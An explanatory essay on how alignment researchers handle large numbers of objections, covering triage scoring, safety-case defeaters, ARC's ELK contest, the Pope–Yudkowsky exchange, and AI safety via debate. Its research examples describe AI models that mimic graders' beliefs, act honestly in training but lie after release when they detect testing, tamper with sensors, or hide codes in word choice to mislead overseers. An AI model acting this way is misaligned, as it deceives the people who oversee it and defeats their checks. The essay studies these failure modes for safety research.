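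Karnofsky drew a conclusion about the institute's competence from its silence on an option, so the same kind of calculation applies. Suppose a careless institute would have a 5% chance of discussing any given proposed solution. If there are dozens of proposals and even a careful institute would discuss only a quarter of them, silence on one raises a 50% suspicion of carelessness to just 56%. But if tool AI is such a strong idea that a careful institute would have a 90% chance of discussing it, silence raises the suspicion to 90%.

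In reply, one commenter accepted that the institute could not respond to every possible critique, but said it should anticipate and answer the stronger ones. The disagreement was then largely about how strong the argument for tool AI was. Another commenter responded that if tool AI really differed from "oracle AI" (an older idea for a system that only answers questions), Karnofsky seemed to be the first to propose it, so it was unreasonable to expect the institute to anticipate an idea that all its other critics had missed.

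Yudkowsky's list shows that tool AI was not an obvious solution to everyone, but it is weaker evidence about what the institute should have noticed. Several of the people he named were computer scientists or novelists with only a side interest in AI safety, and a specialist organisation should consider more options than they did. The commenter's point about critics is better evidence, because people looking for flaws in the institute's plans had a reason to mention a neglected alternative. But that point depends on treating tool AI as new, and Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's proposal a kind of "planning Oracle".

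Most of his reply addressed the proposal itself. A tool powerful enough to plan a cure for cancer would need a detailed model of the world and of what its user wanted, and it would have to explain plans that people could not check. If its designers rewarded it for making users understand its predictions or feel happy with the outcome, it might find harmful ways to do so. Designing a safe tool would therefore require much the same expertise as designing a safe agent. Once he had replied, readers could judge tool AI by the arguments, and the institute's earlier silence was relevant only to their opinion of the institute.

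Yudkowsky addressed only one of the many subjects in Karnofsky's critique. He said so at the start, and at the end he acknowledged the other points also deserved a reply, which he hoped colleagues would provide. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, published a separate reply later that year. Readers of the first reply therefore had little reason to treat its omissions as concessions.

### Whether authors have a duty to reply

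Yudkowsky also wrote that he did not want to be "logically rude". The philosopher Peter Suber used this term in his essay *Logical Rudeness* (1987) for deflecting criticism without answering it. A rude debater explains why the critic disagrees, often using the theory in dispute. For example, a believer in a conspiracy might say that anyone who doubts it has been fooled by the conspirators. Such a theory could still be true, and its defender may be sincere, but critics can't get their arguments considered.

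A proposer in an alignment debate could be rude by attributing every objection to the critic's lack of technical understanding. This is worse than silence because the proposer had time to respond and used it to avoid the question. Similarly, one LessWrong commenter assumes that an author who never replies is just busy, but takes it as strong evidence against the author when a long exchange never produces a direct answer to the original question.

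Others on LessWrong have disagreed about whether silence is acceptable at all. The prolific commenter whom the site later banned argued that authors always have an obligation to answer simple requests for a definition or an example. He wrote that if nobody answers, readers should consider the author ignorant. In place of a direct reply, he would accept a later post or another user's link to an existing answer.

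The head administrator rejected this obligation, saying it was the main complaint about LessWrong in user interviews and a primary reason many of the site's most prominent authors, including Yudkowsky, had stopped taking part. An earlier commenter had said bluntly that "no one has any obligation to answer anyone else's objections". Another said that leaving an argument undefended does not concede anything to an opponent, and that readers should consider the objection for themselves.

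The authors' complaints puzzled one experienced user, who occasionally ignored comments without noticeable consequences and suspected that the pressure one author had described came more from that author's psychology than from the site. Voting may add to the pressure, however. The administrator thought that many people upvoted the banned commenter's questions just because they wanted clarification, but an author who sees a highly upvoted question may reasonably think that a large audience is waiting for a defence.

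The commenter who assumes that silent authors are busy rejected the banned commenter's rule as stated, but accepted a softer version, that readers should trust the post less rather than consider the author ignorant. The administrator agreed, but expected to disagree about how much less. In the earlier calculation, silence adds between about 4 percentage points (for the busy author) and 40 (for the diligent one) to the estimate of a reader who starts at 50%.

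A duty to reply would change those numbers. If everyone on a forum answered nearly every answerable objection, silence would be strong evidence that an objection had no answer, and the banned commenter's rule would be roughly correct. On a forum where authors feel free to ignore comments, the same rule would lead readers to reject many sound proposals. But a duty to reply takes up authors' time. Answering all 40 objections in the previous section's example took most of a working week. Some authors will leave the forum instead, and their proposals will then get no scrutiny there.

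Authors can also tell readers what their silence means by publishing a policy on which criticisms they will answer. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elliot Temple and Corentin Biteau disagreed about whether people should do this. Temple argued that a public commitment helps to counter bias, since people who decide case by case can easily find excuses to ignore an unwelcome critic. Biteau said that he was less busy than Temple and answered everyone. He thought Temple's policy would mainly suit busy people who receive many requests to debate.

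Biteau's approach works as long as few people object. A proposer facing 40 objections might instead announce that within a month they will answer the five with the most votes. Readers would then know not to conclude anything from the lack of a reply to the other 35. If one of the five was still unanswered after the deadline, they would have good reason to suspect that the proposer had no answer.

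## Sorting objections before answering them

Triage means sorting objections, before answering any, by how much an answer matters and how much work it takes. A proposer can first merge duplicates, then restate each objection in words its author would accept, find the claim it challenges, check whether the proposal depends on that claim, and rank the objections that remain. A proposer who instead promises to answer the five most upvoted objections lets readers choose which ones get answered. Votes show which answers people want, but the objection that would defeat the proposal may be a technical one that few readers noticed.

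### From forty objections to a short list

Two objections are duplicates if one answer would settle both, even if they share no words. In the earlier example, a researcher wants to make an AI system honest by training it on questions whose answers graders already know. One commenter writes that the model could learn to say what the graders would believe, and another that it will end up telling people whatever sounds right to them. One reply would probably answer both. A third writes that the model might answer honestly during training and start lying after release. This objection sounds similar but needs a separate reply. The researcher could expose a model that repeats the graders' beliefs by testing it on questions that the graders get wrong, but a model that lies only after release would pass that test if it recognised that it was being tested.

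Merging duplicate objections can save most of the work. Suppose the 40 objections are eight distinct ones with five versions each. Sorting them takes two hours at three minutes each. Writing eight answers at 50 minutes each takes 6 hours 40 minutes, and pointing the other 32 critics to the right answer takes about another hour at two minutes each. The total is under ten hours, while answering all 40 separately would take more than 33.

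The researcher then writes out each distinct objection in a sentence or two and asks its author, "Is this what you mean?" A comment such as "What about deception?" is too vague for anyone to estimate how likely it is to be right. Asking takes a couple of minutes. If the author never replies, the researcher can answer the strongest reading that fits the comment, since other readers may have it in mind.

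Critics can likewise sort proposals before objecting to them. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Paul Christiano restated four people's proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI system to report what it knows, before giving one or two counterexamples to each. He also identified two hopes behind the proposals. One was that other sensors or experiments could reveal that the AI system had tampered with the first sensor. The other was that hidden tampering would resemble tampering that people can see. An objection to either hope counts against every proposal that relies on it. One reader who disagreed with a counterexample quoted the whole passage and argued against it, which is hard to do with a one-line dismissal.

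To find the claim that an objection challenges, the researcher can borrow a distinction from safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds of doubt:

- A rebutting doubt is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, someone trains a small model using the researcher's method and catches it lying.
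- An undermining doubt is a reason to distrust the evidence. The model may have seen the test questions before.
- An undercutting doubt is a reason to think that the conclusion doesn't follow, even if everything said in support of it is true. The comment about the graders' beliefs is of this kind, because a model could answer every training question correctly without being honest.

The researcher can respond to the first objection by inspecting the lying model, and to the second by repeating the test with new questions. The third needs a new argument or a different experiment, because more correct answers of the same kind wouldn't help.

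The next step is to ask whether the proposal's conclusion depends on the claim. The researcher can remove the claim and see whether the conclusion still follows. If the training questions fail, a separate test for dishonesty might save the plan, but backups can share a weakness. If the same graders write both the questions and the test, a doubt about what those graders can recognise affects both, and is much more serious than it would seem if the researcher removed one safeguard at a time.

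### Ranking what remains

The researcher can then give each objection a score:

Score = p × s / h

- p is the probability that the objection is right.
- s is the share of the proposal that fails if it is right.
- h is the number of hours needed to answer it.

Multiplying p by s gives the expected loss, and dividing by h gives the expected loss that the researcher can deal with per hour of work. Suppose three objections remain:

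| Objection | p | s | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The model will learn to say what the graders would believe | 0.3 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| B: Some of the training questions are out of date | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C: The test file accidentally includes the answers | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Objection C comes first. It is probably wrong, but if it is right, the only experiment supporting the proposal is worthless, and checking takes half an hour. A and B tie for second because A has six times the expected loss of B but takes six times as long to answer.

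Starting with C is reasonable even though it has a 95% chance of being wrong. The researcher could check ten objections like it in five hours, and if they were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one was fatal. Answering A takes six hours and has only a 30% chance of revealing a fatal flaw. If a quick check reveals a fatal flaw, the researcher can also repair the proposal before spending a day on the other objections.

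The order depends on the guesses, as the next table shows. Each row after the first changes one guess and keeps the others the same.

| Change | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | C, then A and B |
| C has a 1% chance of being right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | A and B, then C |
| C takes two hours | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | A and B, then C |
| A takes two hours | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | A, C, B |
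| B threatens half the proposal | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | B, C, A |

C ranks first only while its chance of being right is above 2.5%, and intuition is unreliable for probabilities that small. The time estimate is easier to improve. The researcher can open the test file and learn within five minutes whether the check really takes half an hour. For A, the researcher might find that someone has already run most of the necessary experiment.

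The score can also mislead a researcher who has a fixed amount of time. A researcher who has exactly six hours and starts with C won't have time to finish A. Answering C and B would deal with an expected loss of 0.10, but answering A alone would deal with 0.30. With six and a half hours, the researcher could answer both C and A. The ranking works best when each answer takes only a small part of the available time, or when the researcher will eventually answer everything and only needs an order.

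An objection that the researcher already accepts doesn't need a place in the queue, because the researcher can concede it straight away.

### The ELK contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to sort arguments on a much larger scale when it ran a contest for ways to elicit latent knowledge. In the diamond example, the AI system has a "predictor" that predicts what will happen. Entrants had to propose a way to train another part, the "reporter", to answer questions using the predictor's latent knowledge, without producing a human simulator, whose answers only reflect what a viewer would believe.

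The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was now the critic, and an entry had to withstand every known counterexample on its list. Reviewers could reject a strategy as soon as they recognised a listed counterexample to it, without establishing whether the strategy could ever work. One counterexample could also rule out many entries at once. *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of the 197 entries into families according to what defeats them. ARC had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by how similar the entries were.

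One family of proposals would reward reporters whose answers depended on what was really happening. When a hacked camera hides the theft of the diamond, an honest reporter changes its answer, while a human simulator gives the same answer as when the diamond is safe, so rewarding varied answers might favour honesty. The counterexample was a reporter that varies its answers at random, using the predictor's internal state to pick a story that fits the video. This counterexample was already on the list, so the best entries in the family received only honourable mentions, worth $1,000 each.

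Another family of proposals rewarded a reporter for being useful to a second AI system, which might use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state. ARC listed 16 people or teams as prizewinners in this family. A dishonest reporter could be useful by hiding a code in its choice of words, and entries that this trick defeated also got honourable mentions. Other entries restricted the wording or required the answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat those, ARC had to imagine a subtler code, in which the reporter conveyed information by making up details that nobody could check, such as what was happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, and awarded prizes to the entries it could defeat only by making it.

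ARC couldn't always tell whether two counterexamples were duplicates. Some entries limited how much of the predictor a reporter could use. The counterexample to these entries had the same structure as one in the original report but wasn't technically the same. ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether these entries deserved prizes, although most contained other ideas that required a more complicated counterexample.

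The first round of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) ELK contest received 30 proposals from 25 people before 14 January. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists awards of $5,000 to $20,000, totaling $70,000. The contest eventually awarded $274,000, including $250,000 for 32 main prizes, which averaged about $7,800. ARC had offered $50,000 for an approach it had not considered that either was promising enough or took a new idea to break, but no prize was larger than $20,000.

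An entry could take far longer to prepare than to reject. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who had proposed tool AI, encouraged others to enter. He had almost no formal technical education, and after 10 to 15 hours of reading and thinking about counterexamples on walks, he didn't expect to qualify for a prize. He later estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours in total. His proposals would have won $15,000 in the first round, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. If a known counterexample had defeated them, a reviewer could have said so in a sentence.

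ARC did a lot of work before it could reject entries so quickly. By the time it announced the results, its researchers had spent about nine months on the problem, and one coauthor of the original report had logged about 100 hours on that project alone. The list let reviewers apply this work to one entry after another.

The drawback was that a rejected entrant might not understand the reason. One entrant sent ARC two rough ideas and heard that existing counterexamples broadly covered them, so he posted both in a comment thread and asked why. The first idea was to reward the predictor for using concepts that people could recognise, so that researchers examining it would find parts that corresponded to diamonds or robbers. Someone replied that the most effective predictor might use concepts that people couldn't understand. Anyone who insisted on familiar concepts might get a worse predictor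 and lose out to a competitor who didn't.

The entrant asked why this didn't rule out every proposal, since all of them seemed to push an AI system away from the fast option of simulating a human and towards something slower. The next reply drew a distinction he had missed, between slowing the reporter and restricting the predictor. Training the reporter might cost only about 10% as much as training the predictor, so doubling the reporter's cost would add only another 10%, whereas restricting the predictor could make the whole system much less capable. Another reply separately objected that rewarding a system for having interesting parts would produce parts designed to look interesting.

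ARC's verdict on the first idea seems correct under the contest's rules, but it took several people several paragraphs to explain. The entrant's second idea was to have the AI system build a much smaller model that could do the same job, in the hope that simulating a human would be harder to fit into a small model than honest reporting. The person who gave the first reply wasn't sure about this idea and said they might return to it later. A reviewer who only says "already covered" leaves the entrant to work out the rest of the argument, much as a critic does by making a two-line objection.

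Anyone could email ARC an outline of a proposal, and if the reviewers had time, they would reply that it qualified, might qualify if the author clarified a particular issue, was unlikely to qualify, or was hard to understand. ARC also told entrants in advance that it expected better training data alone to be insufficient and would hold proposals that relied on it to a higher standard. After the contest, ARC admitted that it had made many uncertain judgments, had applied slightly different standards in the two halves, and had no time to correct mistakes. It warned that some interesting ideas had received nothing, so failing to win a prize was not a reliable sign that a proposal was bad.

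### Defeaters in safety cases

People who write safety cases also face more doubts than they can easily answer, but they record what happened to each one. A defeater is a recorded doubt about a step of the argument, which they must resolve or accept as a remaining risk. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method that makes the search for defeaters a standard part of the work, and compares it to the way engineers search for hazards and record them in a log.

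Applied to the researcher's honesty proposal, such a record could put each doubt in one of three states:

- Open: The researcher has seen the doubt but has no answer. Nobody yet knows whether the model will stay honest on questions that the graders can't answer.
- Resolved: The doubt turned out to be mistaken, or the researcher changed the proposal to remove it. The test file didn't contain the answers, and the researcher replaced the outdated questions.
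- Accepted: The doubt remains, and the researcher has examined it and decided to go ahead anyway. The graders all come from one country and may share some false beliefs, but the researcher considers this tolerable for a first experiment.

Bloomfield and Rushby's "indefeasibility criterion" requires the people making a case to have dealt with every doubt they identified, and to leave no credible doubt that would change the conclusion. They don't need certainty, and can accept a residual doubt if they have examined it and made a conscious decision about it. A case fails if they haven't consciously addressed a doubt they know about, or if there may be doubts they haven't found. While a case is incomplete, they can mark a gap in the reasoning with an unsupported claim that amounts to "something missing here", so that nobody forgets about it.

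A public record like this would make silence much less ambiguous. Readers who see an objection marked "open" know that the proposer has read it and has no answer yet, so they needn't guess whether the proposer was busy. Writing the entry also takes a minute instead of 50. But an alignment proposer who follows the worst-case rule has less use for the "accepted" category, since the rule doesn't tolerate even rare failures.

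Bloomfield and Rushby also give a way of telling whether a piece of evidence deserves any weight. They ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is:

Weight = (P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

Here e is the evidence and c is the claim. The weight is near 1 if the evidence would be common when the claim is true and rare when it is false, and 0 if it would be equally likely either way. In the paper's example, engineers use the previous version of a system to check a tool that judges test results. The requirements have since changed slightly, and the old results are no evidence of how the tool handles the new requirements, so their weight for that purpose is zero.

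The honesty proposal has the same problem. If an honest model and a human simulator would both answer 99% of the training questions correctly, the weight of a 99% score as evidence of honesty over simulation is (0.99 − 0.99) / (0.99 + 0.99) = 0. Suppose the researcher finds a set of questions on which an honest model would score at least 90% with probability 0.8, and a human simulator with probability 0.2. A score of at least 90% would then have a weight of 0.6. The calculation helps with triage because it shows how much the proposal relied on the evidence that an objection attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough labels such as "low" and "high" to numbers, since the probabilities are a matter of judgment.

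Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to advanced AI systems in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which examined an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The argument's conclusion that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk depends on two claims: that the system wouldn't give attackers significant help with conventional attacks, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. If either is false, the conclusion no longer follows.

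Small doubts add up quickly in an argument of this kind. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the conclusion of a fragment with seven components, all of which had to be true, required 99.3% confidence in each. This follows if the components are independent, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. On the same assumption, 95% confidence in each component would give only about 70% confidence in the conclusion. A proposer might therefore dismiss seven objections as individually unlikely and still have a shaky proposal. The requirement could be less severe if several independent arguments supported the same claim.

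Barrett and colleagues decide which defeaters to investigate first by considering how much each could reduce confidence in the conclusion, whether it threatens the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right and how much effort it would take to resolve. The score above uses nearly the same considerations but doesn't count damage to the logic separately. Counting it separately makes sense because a broken inference can leave the conclusion unsupported even if every individual claim still looks probable. They also tried using several language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't guarantee their accuracy.

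Confidence was hard to quantify even for this small fragment, though trying to do so can improve a safety case by making people examine it closely. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a later work that uses Assurance 2.0, says that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. The triage score is only meant to help a proposer decide what to do next. A proposal with low scores for all its remaining objections could still be unsound, either because the guesses were wrong or because answering the objections would take a long time.

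Keeping a record also takes work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that engineers often deal with defeaters implicitly, by questioning their own arguments as they write, and that addressing these doubts adds claims and evidence to the case. Readers can then object to those additions too. Lists of common defeaters could save some of the effort of finding and grouping them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes one based on published cases but leaves testing with users to future work. A company preparing a safety case can assign staff to all this, while a blogger may only have time to keep a short list of open objections at the end of a post.

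### How sorting goes wrong

The most tempting mistake is to answer the easy objections first. Suppose that 30 of the 40 objections are minor and easy to answer, and each has a 10% chance of being right and would reduce the proposal's value by 5% if it is. The other ten are equally likely to be right, but each would reduce the value by half. A proposer who answers all 30 minor objections has dealt with three-quarters of the list but only 23% of the expected loss. The thread looks thorough, and the proposer may sincerely believe the work is nearly finished. If the unanswered objections mostly challenge claims the proposal depends on, readers can infer that the proposer has probably been choosing which objections to answer by how easy they are.

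An easy objection can also deserve a high score, as objection C does, so a few quick answers at the start prove nothing. It is more suspicious if the serious objections stay at the bottom of the list for months while the proposer keeps answering new minor ones.

Another problem is that proposers are judging objections to their own plans. Someone who has spent months on a plan may honestly put the chance that objection A is right at 3% instead of 30%. The score then falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and A goes to the bottom of the list, where the proposer may never reach it. Bloomfield and Rushby worry about this kind of confirmation bias because the people who write a safety case are trying to show that the system is safe. External reviewers help, but they usually get involved only occasionally and near the end. One remedy Bloomfield and Rushby suggest is writing a "countercase", a full argument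 that the main claim is false. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws.

It takes less work for an alignment proposer to ask a critic to guess p and s for the same objections before seeing the proposer's guesses. If the proposer's figure for A is 3% and the critic's is 40%, A deserves another look, even if neither figure is right. The proposer can also keep the old guesses and check them later. If four of the 20 objections they rated at 5% turned out to be right, when they should have expected one, their other low ratings are probably too low as well.

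The most damaging error is to treat a fatal objection as a quibble. This can happen when the proposer attaches it to the wrong claim. Suppose someone points out that the graders got a few of the training answers wrong. The researcher might treat this as a data quality problem, like the outdated questions, and give it an s of 0.05. But an honest model would disagree with the graders on those questions, while a human simulator would repeat their mistakes. Training would therefore reward the simulator for being dishonest, so s may be close to 1. If the graders had made no mistakes, the two models would score equally, and the researcher could still hope that something else favoured honesty.

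The critic often notices this kind of mistake before the proposer does. If the proposer restates the objection as "some answers need correcting" and the critic replies that this isn't the point, the proposer should find out what the point is before ranking the objection. If the critic keeps rephrasing a doubt after the proposer has answered it, the doubt may also be about a different claim from the one the proposer defended.

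In a less than fatal example from the AI 2027 dispute, the forecasters at first largely left one section of titotal's critique unchecked, and that section contained a symptom of the bug that later moved their median date by nine months. A strange result from published code, such as the model's implication that AI tools had slowed research in 2022, is often like objection C. Even if it is probably harmless, the people who wrote the code can usually start checking it within an hour.

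## Testing part of a long argument instead of all of it

Even after merging duplicate objections and ranking the rest, a proposer may still need a day to write answers, and someone facing a critique as long as titotal's may have only an hour. There are two ways to test part of a long argument, sampling and narrowing. Sampling means examining a few objections and using the results to judge the rest. Narrowing means following one disagreement until it depends on something small enough to check.

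### The exchange between Pope and Yudkowsky

In early 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the Bankless podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of that at about 5%, replied with a long post on LessWrong. He had seen people complain that optimists never engage with the pessimists' specific arguments, so he went through the podcast in order and objected to about 16 claims.

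Yudkowsky commented that the post was "kinda long" and asked which part was strongest, in case he had time to engage with one part as a sample of whether the post held up to a counter-response. He also wondered why Pope had chosen to respond to an off-the-cuff podcast for a lay audience rather than to Yudkowsky's more detailed writing.

Pope pointed Yudkowsky to his objection to a remark about self-improvement, where he was "pretty sure you're just wrong". He said he would be most interested in a reply to his criticism of Yudkowsky's analogy with evolution, but that part was much longer, so he told Yudkowsky to look at whichever he had time for.

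On the podcast, Yudkowsky said that current AI doesn't get smarter "as you run it", as people do over their lives. Pope took him to mean that AI systems don't improve during training, and cited evidence that they get better both at their tasks and at learning from new data. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him. He meant that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, doesn't get smarter each time someone uses it after training. Pope said it hadn't occurred to him that anyone would compare a lifetime of human learning with a single use of a trained model, and thanked Yudkowsky for the clarification.

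Pope then added the correction to his post and argued that the corrected claim was also wrong. He said developers could let a model keep learning while people use it, but this would cost more and let malicious users corrupt the model with bad data. Researchers had already built systems that learn continuously, and these weren't massively more efficient at learning. He concluded that AI systems were worse than people at this kind of learning, but that removing the limit wouldn't produce a sudden leap. The exchange corrected a misreading but didn't resolve the underlying disagreement.

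### What happened to the evolution argument

In Yudkowsky's analogy, natural selection shaped humans for one objective, passing on their genes, yet humans ended up wanting other things, such as ice cream. AI developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score. Yudkowsky expects this to similarly produce a system that scores well in training but wants something else.

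Pope replied that evolution acts on genes, which set up the brain's learning process and its rewards but mostly don't determine what a person learns to value. By contrast, gradient descent directly adjusts the part of an AI system that stores what it has learned. He argued that people like ice cream because eating it rewards them during their own lives, so developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour. He acknowledged that this isn't easy, since developers often don't know exactly which behaviour they are rewarding.

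Yudkowsky's reply in the thread dealt only with self-improvement, and others took up the evolution argument. One commenter, who responded to the whole post in a long series of comments, argued that natural selection and a lifetime of learning can both count as training. The commenter compared a language model's long initial training to evolutionary history, and its later adaptation to a user's input to a single life. By the end, the commenter and Pope had identified their disagreement, which was that Pope counted only the lifetime as training.

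In April 2023, Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* addressed a related prediction, that AI capabilities will suddenly jump ahead of the methods for keeping AI systems aligned. People who expect this jump often point to the rapid rise of humans. Pope attributed that rise to a cause specific to evolution. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture passed some of what people learned on to the next generation. The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The prize prompted a further reply, *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left*. As the reply points out, Pope claimed only that evolution doesn't support any view of AI, including an optimistic one.

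Yudkowsky kept using the analogy. According to *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, it is the primary argument he and Nate Soares give in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for thinking that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed. So the part of Pope's post that Yudkowsky didn't sample was about an argument he considered important enough to make central to a book.

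### Whether the request was fair

Yudkowsky's comment made several readers angry. One called it enraging because people in the field often complain that critics don't engage with their ideas, and Pope had done so. Another thought the request implied that Yudkowsky's time was much more valuable than Pope's, and that he should have made it privately. A reader who had donated to Yudkowsky's institute found it ironic that he, of all people, would complain about length, and said the dismissal slightly lowered their estimate of the probability of doom.

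Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had already debated prominent critics at length and had no duty to answer everyone. They said that asking Pope for his strongest point was better than ignoring the post, and that asking in public let other readers suggest one. They also argued that readers could conclude more from Yudkowsky's answer because Pope had chosen the point. If Yudkowsky had picked a point himself and said that Pope had misunderstood it, readers could have suspected him of choosing an easy target.

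Someone else suggested and set up a prediction market on what Yudkowsky would think of the post if he engaged with it. The market would depend less on which single point was chosen, but it would mostly predict Yudkowsky's opinion, which could be wrong.

Another commenter thought that Pope was really addressing the podcast's audience, so Yudkowsky didn't need to reply at all, and a minimal reply was worse than none. That is reasonable as a matter of manners, but without the reply, Pope's misreading would have stayed in the post and readers would have misunderstood what Yudkowsky had claimed. Yudkowsky's request for a sample was a good one, but his complaint about length made it sound as though he had already decided what the sample would show.

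Yudkowsky also told Pope to pick one item from "A List of Lethalities", his long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and engage with that. Pope answered that he had done so seven months earlier, in a post about the list's item on evolution. That post had received less than 5% as many comments as the new one got in a day. Another commenter's explanation was that people enjoy discussing the flaws in popular, off-the-cuff presentations, and that many LessWrong comments come from people who are slightly annoyed and misunderstanding each other. A narrow objection is quicker to answer, but hardly anyone may read it.

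### What a random sample shows

Suppose a proposer numbers the objections on a long list, draws a few at random and finds that every one fails, meaning that a fair-minded reader would accept the answer to it. If a share q of the list is sound, the chance that k random draws all fail is:

(1 − q)^k

The largest share consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

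q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If more than this share were sound, k failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The formula works for lists much longer than the sample. On a list of 40, each draw noticeably reduces the number left, so the last column of the table uses an exact count.

| Random objections that all fail | Share of a long list that could still be sound | Number out of 40 that could still be sound |
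|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 38 |
| 3 | 63% | 24 |
| 5 | 45% | 17 |
| 10 | 26% | 9 |
| 20 | 14% | 4 |

If three objections are checked and all fail, most of the list could still be sound. Checking 20 would take nearly 17 hours at 50 minutes per answer, and even if all 20 failed, four of the remaining 20 could be sound. These are upper limits, and the list may well contain no sound objections.

A reader can learn more about the critic from a sample. Suppose a reader thinks a critic is equally likely to be careful, with 30% of objections sound, or careless, with only 2% sound. If three objections picked at random turn out to be unsound, the probability that the critic is careful falls from 50% to 27%. If ten do, it falls to 3%. That may be enough for the reader to decide whether the rest of the list is worth checking.

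Under the builder-breaker rule, a single sound objection defeats a proposal, so examining ten of 40 objections isn't enough to clear it. If the critic is careless and the objections are independent, there is still a 45% chance that at least one of the 30 unexamined objections is sound. If exactly one of the 40 is sound, a random sample of ten misses it 75% of the time, and the proposer would have to examine 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling can, however, help people decide what to read next.

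### Who should choose the sample

A critic usually has some idea which objections are best, and sampling at random ignores this. Suppose a reader thinks a list of 40 objections has a 50% chance of containing one sound objection and otherwise contains none. The next table shows what the reader should believe if all the sampled objections fail.

| Choice of sample | Chance of including the sound objection, if there is one | Probability that the list contains one, after the sample fails |
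|---|---|---|
| The answerer picks, and avoids the sound one | 0% | 50% |
| One at random | 2.5% | 49% |
| Ten at random | 25% | 43% |
| The critic picks one, and would choose the sound one half the time | 50% | 33% |
| The critic picks one, and would choose the sound one 90% of the time | 90% | 9% |

One objection chosen by a critic with decent judgment is worth more than ten chosen at random, and answering it takes a tenth of the time. If the answerer picks only easy objections, readers learn nothing new, however good the answers are. Even if the answerer picks the hardest objection, readers can't tell that it is the hardest without studying the others.

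The critic can still choose poorly. Pope seems to have named the objection he was most confident about, though he considered another more important. The triage score separates these two qualities, using p for the probability that an objection is right and s for how much depends on it. A third reader thought Pope's best objection was a different one, that the range of AI minds people are likely to build is much narrower than Yudkowsky suggested. Because a critic asked for the strongest point may choose something easy to prove, someone testing an argument should instead ask, "Which of these objections, if you're right, would weaken the argument most?"

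The self-improvement exchange also shows that a sample can be hard to score. Pope's objection didn't work against what Yudkowsky had meant, but the revised objection was still unresolved. A reader might count that as one failure out of one, or as no result. Misreading a spoken remark is also weak evidence about the evolution argument, which Yudkowsky had made many times in writing.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a different rule for choosing. The reader continues until they find an important error, then describes it and gives the author a chance to respond. If the response doesn't change the reader's mind, they explain the error in it. They stop after three errors. Each error must be a bad inference, a missing explanation or a false fact, not just a conclusion the reader disagrees with. This limits the work and makes it harder to dismiss a critique on instinct, and a critic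 who knows the rule can put the best objections first. The writer admits this is a compromise, because the reader may be wrong about all three errors.

A proposer with half a day could combine these methods by answering two objections chosen by the critic and three chosen at random. Five answers would take a little over four hours. The critic's choices would test the most dangerous objections, and the random ones would show whether the rest of the list was worth reading.

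### AI safety via debate

Sampling works best on a list of separate objections. When an argument is a chain of connected steps, it makes more sense to look for the step the two sides disagree about. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a method for supervising AI systems whose answers are too complicated for people to check.

Two AI systems give different answers to a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, somebody asks where to go on holiday, and one system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.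 The judge now only has to consider how long it takes to get a passport, instead of comparing everything about the two destinations.

The amount of checking this avoids grows quickly with the size of the argument. If a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, for four levels, there are 10,000 claims at the bottom. If one of those is false, checking ten at random would find it 0.1% of the time. But a debater who knows where the mistake is can choose the claim that leads to it at each level, so after four choices the judge has to check only one claim. If that claim turns out to be true, the judge also has some evidence that the other 9,999 are true, because the opponent had every reason to choose a false one.

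Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from the theory of computation. A judge who can only do quick calculations can check answers to problems in a class called NP if one untrusted system supplies a short proof. If two systems debate perfectly, the same judge can correctly answer problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes problems such as working out who wins a game when every move allows many replies. But perfect debating may require enormous computing power, so the result doesn't describe what real systems can do.

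The paper also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. When it saw six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, with one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

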